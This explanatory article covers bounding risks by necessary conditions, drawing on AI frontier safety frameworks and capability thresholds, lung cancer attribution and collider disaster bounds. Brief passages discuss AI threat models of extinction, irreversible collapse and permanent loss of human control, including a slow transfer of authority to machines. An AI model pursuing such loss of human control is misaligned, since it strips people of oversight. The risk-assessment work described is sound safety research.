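# Bounding AI threat scenarios by their constraints

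## What it means to bound a threat by its constraints

Bounding a threat by its constraints means arguing that a harm can be no more likely, or no larger, than a stated limit, because of what would have to happen first. Most assessments of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) start from what an attacker could do with a given system, or what the system could do on its own. Some researchers start instead from the obstacles an attacker or an AI system would have to overcome before serious harm occurred. They have applied this reasoning to human extinction, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

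Bounding a threat by its constraints is appealing because evidence about AI catastrophes is scarce. An actuary can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way because none has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, explains that to show that a risk model works, people need real outcomes to compare it with, but the purpose of an AI risk model is to prevent those outcomes.

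The existing evidence is indirect and uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports solid empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and from software vulnerabilities. For risks that may arrive with future systems, researchers have modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The report calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof leaves society exposed. Developers face a similar problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that work on protections has to begin before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would make them necessary.

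A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and under what conditions. A *capability* is what an AI system, or a person using it, is able to do. A *constraint* is anything that limits a harm regardless of what the actor intends, such as a physical limit, a scarce resource, a missing skill or the need for other people's help. A *bound* is a limit that, according to some argument, a quantity does not exceed. It differs from a best estimate because an analyst may think a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance but only be able to defend a bound of one in twenty.

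### Capability thresholds

Industries with long records can set limits on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard, under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues judged the available risk estimates for AI too unreliable for such decisions. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability beyond which a model needs extra safety measures, because abilities are easier to test than risks.

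Most leading developers work this way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The practice can change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not supply them. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix.

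Google DeepMind's account of misuse illustrates the usual method. Analysts first build realistic threat models of the most plausible pathways to harm, describing who might misuse a model, what those people want, what the model would let them do, and how much damage could follow. From these they derive a threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. Evaluators then test the model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. If it does badly, the company can make what Shah and colleagues call an inability case, a structured argument that the model cannot help cause the harm and so needs no special protection. If it does well, the company has to add protections such as monitoring, restricted access and security against theft.

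The DeepMind paper names several weaknesses in this approach. A threshold of "meaningful" help to an amateur doesn't specify how much help that is or which weapons count. Ethics and cost prevent evaluators from testing the whole route to a biological weapon, so they may have to rely on a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge. They also cannot test continuously, so they must leave a safety margin between rounds. Scores depend on how hard the testers try, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless they tried hard to elicit it. Some further technique will always raise scores, and how much effort is enough remains an open question.

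The inability case is a small instance of bounding a threat by its constraints. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. It also sets "tracked" levels below these, for significant risks that may appear at lower ability. If a model reaches no level of either kind, Google deems its risk acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to such harm. This argument depends entirely on the missing ability, so it fails once a model has that ability, which has now happened. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws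 and work out how to exploit them against many well-defended targets, without a human directing each step.

Crossing a threshold does not determine how likely harm is. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers choose to do, the state of the target and the defences around it. Meta's framework sets thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. But passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show that it also covers constraints, by providing for further threat modelling to establish whether "there are still barriers to realizing the catastrophic outcome".

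### From a necessary condition to a limit on probability

The logic rests on the idea of a necessary condition, something without which a given scenario cannot happen. Suppose a scenario S needs both A and B. The probability that A and B both occur is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last factor is at most 1, so the product cannot exceed P(A). Swapping A and B shows that it cannot exceed P(B) either. Since S cannot happen without both,

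P(S) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

If a threat has ten necessary conditions, its probability can be no higher than the smallest of their ten probabilities. An analyst can set this limit without knowing how the conditions influence one another. The analyst can also leave most of them unestimated, because treating a condition as certain never makes the limit too low.

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, an analyst wants an upper bound on the chance that, within ten years, a criminal group uses AI to black out a whole country for a month. The analyst assumes the group needs both an AI system able to take over the grid's control software and an employee who lets the group into a control network that has no outside connection. The analyst puts the chance of the group having the AI system at 60% and the chance of it having the employee's help at no more than 2%. Because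 the group needs both, the chance of the scenario is at most 2%. That bound would hold even if the group were certain to have the AI system, so the analyst doesn't need to forecast AI progress, provided that better AI doesn't also make the employee's help more likely, for instance by helping the group deceive an employee.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1.2%, but this is valid only if A and B are independent, or at least not positively correlated. In AI scenarios, they often are positively correlated. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, but the assumption is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the dependence directly soon becomes laborious, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have forty-five.

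The chance that every step in a scenario succeeds can be no higher than the chance of its least likely step. This bound holds even when the steps are not independent, but it can be weak. If ten necessary steps each have an even chance of success, multiplying gives about one in a thousand, while this rule shows only that the chance is at most one in two. Unless the analyst can also show that success at one step does little to predict success at the next, a single very hard step gives a tighter bound than many moderately hard ones.

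The bound then depends on the evidence for the tightest condition, here the 2%. Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and find fault with all three. Test scores can show that an ability exists but not how often anyone will use it to do harm. Incident records seldom show what AI contributed. Experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to calibrate on. Still, a constraint can be better documented than the catastrophe it limits. In the example, no country has suffered a blackout caused by AI, but utilities may well have decades of experience with disloyal staff.

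### Two ways the inference fails

The condition may not have been necessary. For example, the isolated control network might turn out to have a forgotten outside connection. The group would then no longer need an employee, so B would drop out and the limit would rise from 2% to the 60% attached to A. The arithmetic was correct, but the assumption that the group needed an employee was false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an AI system without direct access to outside tools can still do damage in the world, because people may act on what it tells them. The paper also warns against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into a single risk score. A zero for any factor would make the whole score zero, which is right only if that factor is indispensable to the pathway in question.

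Or the analyst may have left out another route to the same harm. A faulty software update, written by an AI system and installed by every utility at once, could black out the invented country without any criminals or disloyal employee. If that route has a chance of at most 5%, the chance of a month-long blackout by either route is at most 2% + 5% = 7%. Such a sum limits the overall chance of the harm only if the list of routes is complete. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk of one pathway, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it, and a claim about overall risk requires examining the alternatives and the weaknesses that several pathways share.

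Missing a scenario is the harder failure to guard against, because nobody can find what is missing from a list by inspecting it. Jackson and colleagues found no objective test of when a set of scenarios is complete. Even in cybersecurity, where catalogues of attack techniques are well developed, coverage remains partial. They conclude that many present methods may in effect produce lower bounds on total risk. Even if an analyst has a sound upper bound on the harm from every scenario studied, the sum of those bounds can be lower than the total harm. Capability thresholds have the same problem, since Google derives its critical levels from the *main foreseeable* paths to harm. A model below those levels may still contribute to harm by a path that nobody foresaw.

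### Likelihood and severity

A constraint can limit an event's severity (how much harm it would cause) as well as its likelihood. Suppose the invented country has 12 million households and a third of them have their own power supply. A grid blackout then leaves at most 8 million households without electricity, however skilled the attacker and however likely the blackout. Multiplying this by the 2% limit on probability gives an upper bound of 160,000 households on the expected harm from the criminal route.

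The distinction matters most for extinction, where evidence of a terrible disaster can pass for evidence of the end of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two apart with an accounting identity:

P(existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q) + r.

Here p is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Q is the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids every permanent endpoint under consideration: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. The term r covers permanent endpoints reached without any such catastrophe, for example through a slow transfer of authority to machines. People live spread across the globe in very different circumstances, which affects Q but does little to reduce p. An analyst who bounds only p × (1 − Q) leaves out r, which is another case of the omitted-route error.

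*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) also separates likelihood from severity. It adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Because historical data on severe AI harms are scarce or absent, assessors estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. The upper edge of a band reflects an assessor's judgement of where the value lies. It becomes a bound in the sense used here only when an argument shows why the value cannot be higher.

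### A way of reasoning without a common name

Several published analyses reason from constraints, but they have no common name or procedure. Sienicki and Sienicki write of a "pathway-and-barrier approach", while Google DeepMind researchers write of inability. Wisakanto and colleagues liken their bands to probability bounds analysis, a technique for working with intervals. RAND, an American research institute, has examined what AI would have to overcome to cause human extinction. Other researchers study the same threats with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, or with reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases that supply a starting probability.

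The wider field is no more settled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what it is. Modellers can choose among fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other structures, and two groups that choose differently may be unable to compare their results for the same scenario. The workshop paper does tie the kind of estimate to the decision. A lower bound or a rough sense of direction may be enough to rank protective measures, but an assessor deciding whether a system has crossed an intolerable level of risk may need conservative assumptions and an upper bound.

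## Bounding analysis in health risk assessment

Health researchers started using upper bounds because of a different problem. They usually estimate deaths from a pollutant by working out how much of it escapes, how it spreads, how much people take in, and how much extra disease each dose causes. When a disease has several causes, some poorly understood, separate estimates of this kind can add up to more deaths than occurred.

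In 2001 Granger Morgan, a researcher in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a short article, "The neglected art of bounding analysis", that knowledge of a disease's well-studied causes limits how much the poorly studied ones can contribute. If smoking alone accounts for most lung cancer deaths, for example, diesel exhaust cannot account for most of them too. *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks* (Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan, 2004) turned this idea into a calculation for lung cancer in the United States and described the result as a "reality check" on estimates for the minor causes.

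### The lung cancer calculation

An archived draft of the article, *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*, sets out the whole calculation, which starts from a count of deaths. According to death certificates, the US lung cancer death rate in 2000 was 56.5 per 100,000 people, or about 159,200 deaths. The count is not exact because doctors sometimes misdiagnose lung cancer, but the final bound is a percentage, so an analyst can apply it to a corrected total.

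Ha-Duong and colleagues then gave each well-studied cause a lowest and a highest *attributable fraction*, the share of deaths that would not happen if nobody were exposed to that cause. For smoking, they started from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that active smoking caused 81% of lung cancer deaths in 1999, and 83% with second-hand smoke included. These estimates may be too low because the CDC used 1999 smoking rates, but the people who died had mostly smoked in earlier decades, when smoking was more common. Ha-Duong and colleagues chose a range of 70% to 95%.

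Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in houses. Studies of household radon had given no clear result, so a committee of the US National Research Council extrapolated from 11 studies of underground miners, covering 68,000 men and 2,700 lung cancer deaths. The miners had breathed far more radon than most people do at home. The committee assumed that risk falls in proportion to exposure and that no level is completely safe. Its central estimates were that radon causes 10% to 15% of lung cancer deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 21%. Ha-Duong and colleagues used that interval as their range.

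Nobody collects statistics on lung cancers caused by asbestos. Death certificates record mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in most cases, and it killed 2,384 Americans in 2000. Among people who sued over asbestos, there were seven lung cancer claims for every three mesothelioma claims. That ratio implies at most about 5,560 lung cancer deaths from asbestos at work, or 3.5% of all lung cancer deaths. Other methods gave similar figures, and the final estimate was 1% to 5%.

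Some people would get lung cancer without exposure to any carcinogen. Death rates among lifelong non-smokers are mostly around 5 or 6 per 100,000, and Ha-Duong and colleagues guessed that at least half of those deaths had some outside cause. They therefore set the background rate at 3 per 100,000. By their figures about a quarter of the population had no exposure to smoking, radon or asbestos, and the background rate in that group comes to roughly 2,200 deaths, or 1.4% of the total. (The draft prints 1.3%.)

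| Cause | Lowest share | Highest share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, active and passive | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| Radon in homes | 2% | 21% | 19 points |
| Asbestos at work | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

Everything else goes into a residual group that includes arsenic, nickel, silica, soot, diesel exhaust and outdoor air pollution. If researchers knew the other shares exactly, they could find the residual by subtraction. They only have ranges, and the highest shares add up to 121%, which is impossible. The lowest shares are more useful:

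100% − 70% − 2% − 1% = 27%.

By this calculation, the residual group causes at most 27% of lung cancer deaths, or about 43,000 a year. Subtracting the background deaths as well lowers the limit to 25.6%.

This subtraction is valid only if the lowest share for smoking counts deaths due to smoking alone. The usual attributable fraction also includes deaths that smoking and radon caused together, since those would not have happened without smoking either.

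### What imprecise probabilities add

Ha-Duong and colleagues handled such overlaps with *imprecise probabilities*, which represent incomplete knowledge by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. They grouped the deaths by which causes remained possible. One group holds deaths that only smoking could have caused, another holds deaths that smoking, radon or both could have caused, and so on. With four causes (smoking, radon, asbestos and the residual), there are sixteen possible groups, including one for the background deaths.

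The lower bound for smoking is then the number of deaths in the smoking-only group. The upper bound is the number in all the groups that include smoking. The difference, 25 points, consists of deaths that smoking shares with some other possible cause.

Nobody can observe the size of these groups, and many different sizes would fit the ranges. To choose among them, the researchers used a measure called *unspecificity*, the average number of possible causes per death. It equals one if every death has exactly one possible cause, and four if nobody can rule out any cause for any death. To claim as little knowledge as possible, they picked the allocation with the highest unspecificity that still fitted the ranges. *Bounding Analysis of Lung Cancer Risks Using Imprecise Probabilities*, their 2003 conference paper, explains that they also ruled out any group with three or more possible causes, because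 little evidence existed about such deaths and they assumed there were too few to matter.

By this calculation, the residual group causes between 0% and 3.2% of lung cancer deaths, or at most about 5,100 a year. The draft and the conference paper give the same ranges and result, and a commentary printed alongside the journal article quotes the article's range for smoking and its 3.2% figure.

The 3.2% is far below the 27% from subtraction, and a short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Deaths with a single possible cause make up 73% of the total (70 + 2 + 1) and background deaths another 1.4%. The highest unspecificity leaves no deaths that only the residual group could have caused, so the remaining 25.6% all have two possible causes. Counting each of these deaths once under each of its causes gives 51.2 points. Smoking accounts for 25 of them, radon for 19 and asbestos for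 4, which leaves

2 × 25.6 − (25 + 19 + 4) = 3.2.

The low figure therefore depends on the rule that no death has more than two possible causes. If three were allowed, a death that smoking and radon might have caused could also count towards the residual group. With the same ranges, the residual could then be up to 25.6%, almost as high as the figure from plain subtraction.

The rule would also raise the upper limit on the residual from 3.2% to 6.2% if better research cut radon's highest share from 21% to 18%. But learning more about radon is no reason to think other causes could account for more deaths.

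### Greenland's critique

In the commentary, *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology* (2004), Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, advised against using the method as proposed.

Greenland's main objection was that Ha-Duong and colleagues never defined an input bound. Greenland asked why they put smoking's lowest share at 0.70 rather than 0.67 or 0.75. If they were certain that the true share exceeded 0.70, they should have explained how they knew and whether they were equally certain about 0.75. If they were not certain, they should have stated how confident they were. None of the estimates they cited came close to 0.70, and they had not worked out how far errors in the data might move those estimates. Greenland suspected that they had picked a round number, and suggested that a society that counted in twelves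 would have chosen eight twelfths (0.67) or nine twelfths (0.75) instead.

The choice makes a large difference. With 0.67, the same calculation gives a residual of up to 6.2%, nearly double the published figure. With 0.75, it has no solution because no allocation of deaths fits all the ranges.

Greenland then questioned the formula for background deaths, which treats exposures as independent, as if smokers were no more likely than other people to work with asbestos. Unhealthy habits, homes and jobs tend to cluster in the same people, and Greenland noted that the authors conceded this in a footnote. In this example the assumption probably makes the bound too high. If exposures overlapped as much as the figures allow, half the population would have none of the three exposures, background deaths would rise to almost 2.7% of the total, and the residual could be no more than about 0.7%. An upper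 bound that is too high is still valid, but in another application the same assumption could make the bound too low.

The ban on three-way interactions is harder to defend. The stated reason was that little was known about such interactions, and Greenland replied that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The commentary objected that readers could not tell whether the result was sensitive to this assumption. It is, since the assumption accounts for nearly all of the gap between 3.2% and 27%.

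Greenland also rejected the paper's claim that if a later study attributed more than 3.2% of lung cancer deaths to the residual group, that study's assumptions needed re-examination and its upper estimate should be constrained. Greenland called this a complete non sequitur, because the bounding analysis might be wrong instead.

Ha-Duong and colleagues tested a projection by two associations of air-quality officials that diesel exhaust would cause about 1,790 cancers a year. That was well under 3% of lung cancer deaths, so it fell within the limit for the whole residual group. Nine years later, *Exposure-Response Estimates for Diesel Engine Exhaust and Lung Cancer Mortality* (Vermeulen, Silverman and colleagues, 2013) combined three studies of American truckers and miners and estimated that diesel exhaust causes about 6% of annual lung cancer deaths. Diesel exhaust is only one member of the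 residual group, but this estimate is almost twice the limit for the whole group.

A conflict like this doesn't show which analysis is wrong. Vermeulen and colleagues wrote that their 6% estimate rested on broad assumptions. About five of the six percentage points come from ordinary outdoor air. For that part, they assumed that everyone had breathed the average level measured in Vancouver in the 1990s, and they extended the risk seen in heavily exposed workers down to that level. The 3.2%, however, depends on ruling out three-way interactions, and the 6% is compatible with the 27% from plain subtraction.

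### Would a full probabilistic analysis be better?

Greenland's last argument was that a sound bounding analysis would need careful definitions, a review of the evidence and extensive tests of its assumptions. Anyone prepared to do all that, Greenland argued, might as well carry out a full probabilistic analysis, which would give a better picture of the uncertainty. One option is a Monte Carlo analysis, in which the analyst assigns a probability distribution to each possible source of error, such as mistaken records of who smoked, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those distributions and recalculates the result. Moving the edge of a distribution from 0.70 to 0.67 would change such a result only slightly, because little of the probability lies near the edge, whereas a bounding analysis uses only the edges.

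Casman, Ha-Duong and Morgan replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Sander Greenland's Critique of Bounding Analysis* (2004). They wrote that they had never meant to replace standard risk assessment. They use standard methods for causes with good data and a bound for the rest because, they argued, nobody can specify the distributions that a full analysis of those poorly understood causes needs. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) had made the related argument that without considerable data, an analyst can usually get results from Monte Carlo methods only by making assumptions. *Estimating the Fraction of Disease Caused by One Component* (Cox, 2009) later recommended bounds for lung cancer on similar grounds.

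The reply is convincing about what bounds are for, but only partly answers the charge that they lack a definition. Casman and colleagues explained that a bound is the highest or lowest share that an expert believes possible, not a best estimate or a confidence limit. To get an upper bound, for instance, they ask for "the highest value that you believe" a cause's share could be. This makes clear what an expert should report, but not how the expert gets to 0.70, and it doesn't allow for the chance that the expert's whole argument is mistaken. Casman and colleagues thought that an elaborate treatment of uncertainty about the bounds would be out of place in a method meant only to get the answer into "the right ballpark".

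Greenland had little faith in experts as a source of numbers. In Greenland's experience, specialists often take a lack of statistical significance as evidence of no effect, even when the studies were too small to detect one. They may also have a professional or financial interest in the answer. Greenland preferred meta-analysis, which pools the results of published studies by a stated procedure. Casman and colleagues agreed that good data are better than expert opinion, but saw no feasible alternative to expert opinion where such data are missing. They interviewed experts in the experts' own offices, with reference materials at hand, and one research director stopped several times to phone colleagues and have them check figures. They also reported each expert's bounds separately so that readers could see the disagreement. Morgan restated the position ten years later in *Use (and abuse) of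 expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), warning that consulting experts is neither a cheap nor an easy substitute for research.

Casman and colleagues conceded more on the mathematics than their tone suggests. They had learned from their first expert interview that they did not need to ban three-way interactions. They had also found a simpler rule, under which the upper bound on the residual equals one minus the sum of the other causes' lower bounds. This is the plain subtraction again, and it gives 27% with the article's figures. They did not report that number, and wrote that the example was only meant to illustrate the method and that their interviews were producing different values. Still, 27% is much easier to defend than the other limit obtained from these inputs.

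### The missing total in AI risk

Even the looser limit has the advantage of starting from a count of deaths that had already happened, which no bound on AI catastrophe can do. If about 159,200 Americans died of lung cancer in 2000 and smoking alone caused at least 70% of those deaths, then all other causes account for at most about 47,800. Anyone who estimates 60,000 deaths from air pollution alone must dispute the count or the share for smoking. Comparing estimates with the count also shows when their total is too high, even if each looks reasonable, as with the estimates that added up to 121%.

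There are no AI catastrophes to count, so an analyst cannot find a poorly understood cause's share by subtracting the other causes from a known total. The chances of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, but that limit would allow five separate pathways to catastrophe to have a 3% chance each, for a total of 15%, or a 10% chance each, for a total of 50%.

Analysts of AI risk therefore have to take their bounds from necessary conditions, such as finding a disloyal employee in the invented blackout. Greenland's question also applies to these bounds. An analyst who puts the chance of finding such an employee at no more than 2% should be able to explain why the bound isn't 3%.

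## The chance that the argument behind a bound is wrong

An analyst who can answer Greenland's question, and explain why a bound is 2% and not 3%, may still have made a mistake elsewhere in the argument. Physicists faced this problem around 2000, when they tried to bound the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth, with no record of such disasters to work from. The bounds they published were so low that even a small chance of an error in the reasoning mattered more than the figures.

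### The argument from cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, collided gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. Before it opened, some people worried that it might create a black hole or set off "vacuum decay", in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state. The most widely discussed fear was that it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

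In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four necessary conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, carry a negative charge, and be something gold collisions could make. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely, mostly on theoretical grounds.

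Theory can be wrong, so Jaffe and colleagues also looked at natural collisions. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting each other and other matter for billions of years. According to a 1983 estimate by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had already occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Since none of the natural collisions had set off vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

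For strangelets they used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space strike iron on its surface about 60 billion times a second, or some 10²⁸ times in its history, and have not destroyed it. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. They calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

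This reasoning holds only if natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) pointed out a difference that could invalidate the Moon argument. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to come to rest intact. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon would send any strangelet onward at almost the speed of light, and it would probably break apart in its next collision.

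Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and the affected stars would later explode much like supernovae. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, which limits how often such explosions could happen. From this limit they calculated that the chance of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet was at most about two in a billion per year.

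### Kent's objections

Adrian Kent, a physicist at the University of Cambridge, played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), looking for ways each bound could fail. Kent did not claim that the risk was large or challenge the theoretical case against strangelets.

The Moon bound depended on which collisions were assumed to be capable of making dangerous strangelets. RHIC would collide gold with gold, while most of the lunar evidence concerned iron. Jaffe and colleagues had bounds ranging from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. But if only collisions between two nuclei about as heavy as gold can make dangerous strangelets, too few have happened on the Moon to give any bound. Kent complained that the reviewers noted this in their analysis but left it out of their conclusions.

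The supernova bound assumed that strangelets would survive in space long enough to reach a star. A strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth if RHIC made it, but would almost always decay before reaching a star. Strangelets might also become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main thing they would meet in space, and grow only by absorbing heavier nuclei. These properties may be far-fetched, but physicists need theory to get a bound from observations. Kent argued that to defend a bound of one in a billion, they have to be at least that confident in every assumption behind it.

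Scientists don't normally need such confidence. In everyday research they often ignore a hypothesis that has at most a 1% chance of being right, and they seldom take seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses. Kent thought this sensible, because science would slow down if everyone chased unlikely ideas. A scientist who wrongly dismisses an unlikely idea usually only misses a discovery. But if the idea concerns the destruction of the Earth, a one in 100 chance of being wrong, or even one in a million, is "alarmingly high".

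Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, translated the bounds into expected deaths. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the supernova bound is two in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest Moon bound allows 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. At two in a billion per year, the bound from Dar and colleagues would permit one expected catastrophe in 500 million years, a period for which they had written that RHIC could safely run.

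None of these figures is an estimate of the risk, which may well be zero. Kent judged a bound by whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. After these criticisms, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their claim that some of their bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". In their revised review, they rely on the theoretical arguments and take no position on what risk would be acceptable.

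Kent made an error too, doubling one of the published Moon bounds by mistake. A note added in 2015 corrects it and explains a weakness in how the reviewers had derived the bounds. They had set each bound at the risk per collision that would lead to one expected strangelet disaster on the Moon so far. At that level of risk the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence that the true risk is lower. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence would take three expected disasters, which makes every Moon bound about three times higher.

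RHIC opened in 2000, and *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) reviews a quarter century of discoveries there. A machine with a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the Earth would most likely have run safely too, so RHIC's safe operation doesn't show that the bounds were correct.

### A formula for argument error

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned Kent's worry into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a safety report does not give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

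P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A).

The figure in the report is P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(not-A) is the chance that the argument has a flaw, and P(X|not-A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

In their illustrative example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and gives catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance even if there is one. The total is

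(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. More precise work on the one in a billion would hardly change the total.

The formula also limits what a bound can promise. P(X|not-A) cannot exceed 1, so

P(X) ≤ P(X|A) + P(not-A).

If nobody knows anything about what happens when the argument fails, the report in this example supports a bound of about one in a thousand.

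Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters most for tiny probabilities. A small chance of error might turn 10% into 10.001%, a negligible change. But the change is that small only if the argument is almost certainly sound, and many arguments about AI are much weaker than that. In the invented blackout, the 2% limit holds only if the criminals need a disloyal employee. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that they don't need one, and that the limit would then be 60%. The overall limit is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%, almost four times the original.

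The hardest number to find is P(X|not-A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not-A) would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

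Jaffe and colleagues had already written that the loopholes in their Moon and supernova bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If a bound fails because strangelets decay in space, the theoretical reasons for doubting that RHIC could make them still hold, so P(X|not-A) stays small. This defence is weaker if A stands for the whole safety case, including the theory, because we would then have little basis for estimating how likely disaster would be.

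### How often scientific arguments contain errors

To estimate P(not-A), Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other work. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers in one large database. The researchers who counted these retractions estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 followed honest mistakes, not misconduct. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum because many flawed papers are never withdrawn.

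Simple arithmetic goes wrong too. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose in about 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depend on it. Risk assessors have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggested that they make one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

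A correct calculation can still rest on a bad model or a bad theory. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because the theory of the time did not include radioactivity, a source of extra heat that nobody yet knew about. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three factors: the chances that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given that theory, and that its calculations are right.

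The supernova argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound of two in a billion.

Most of these error rates come from medicine, and Ord and colleagues accept that rates may be lower in the hard sciences. Most rounding errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, so an analyst who counts them in P(not-A) should use a very low P(X|not-A). Combining the 11% with a chance of disaster that applies only to fundamental mistakes would exaggerate the risk.

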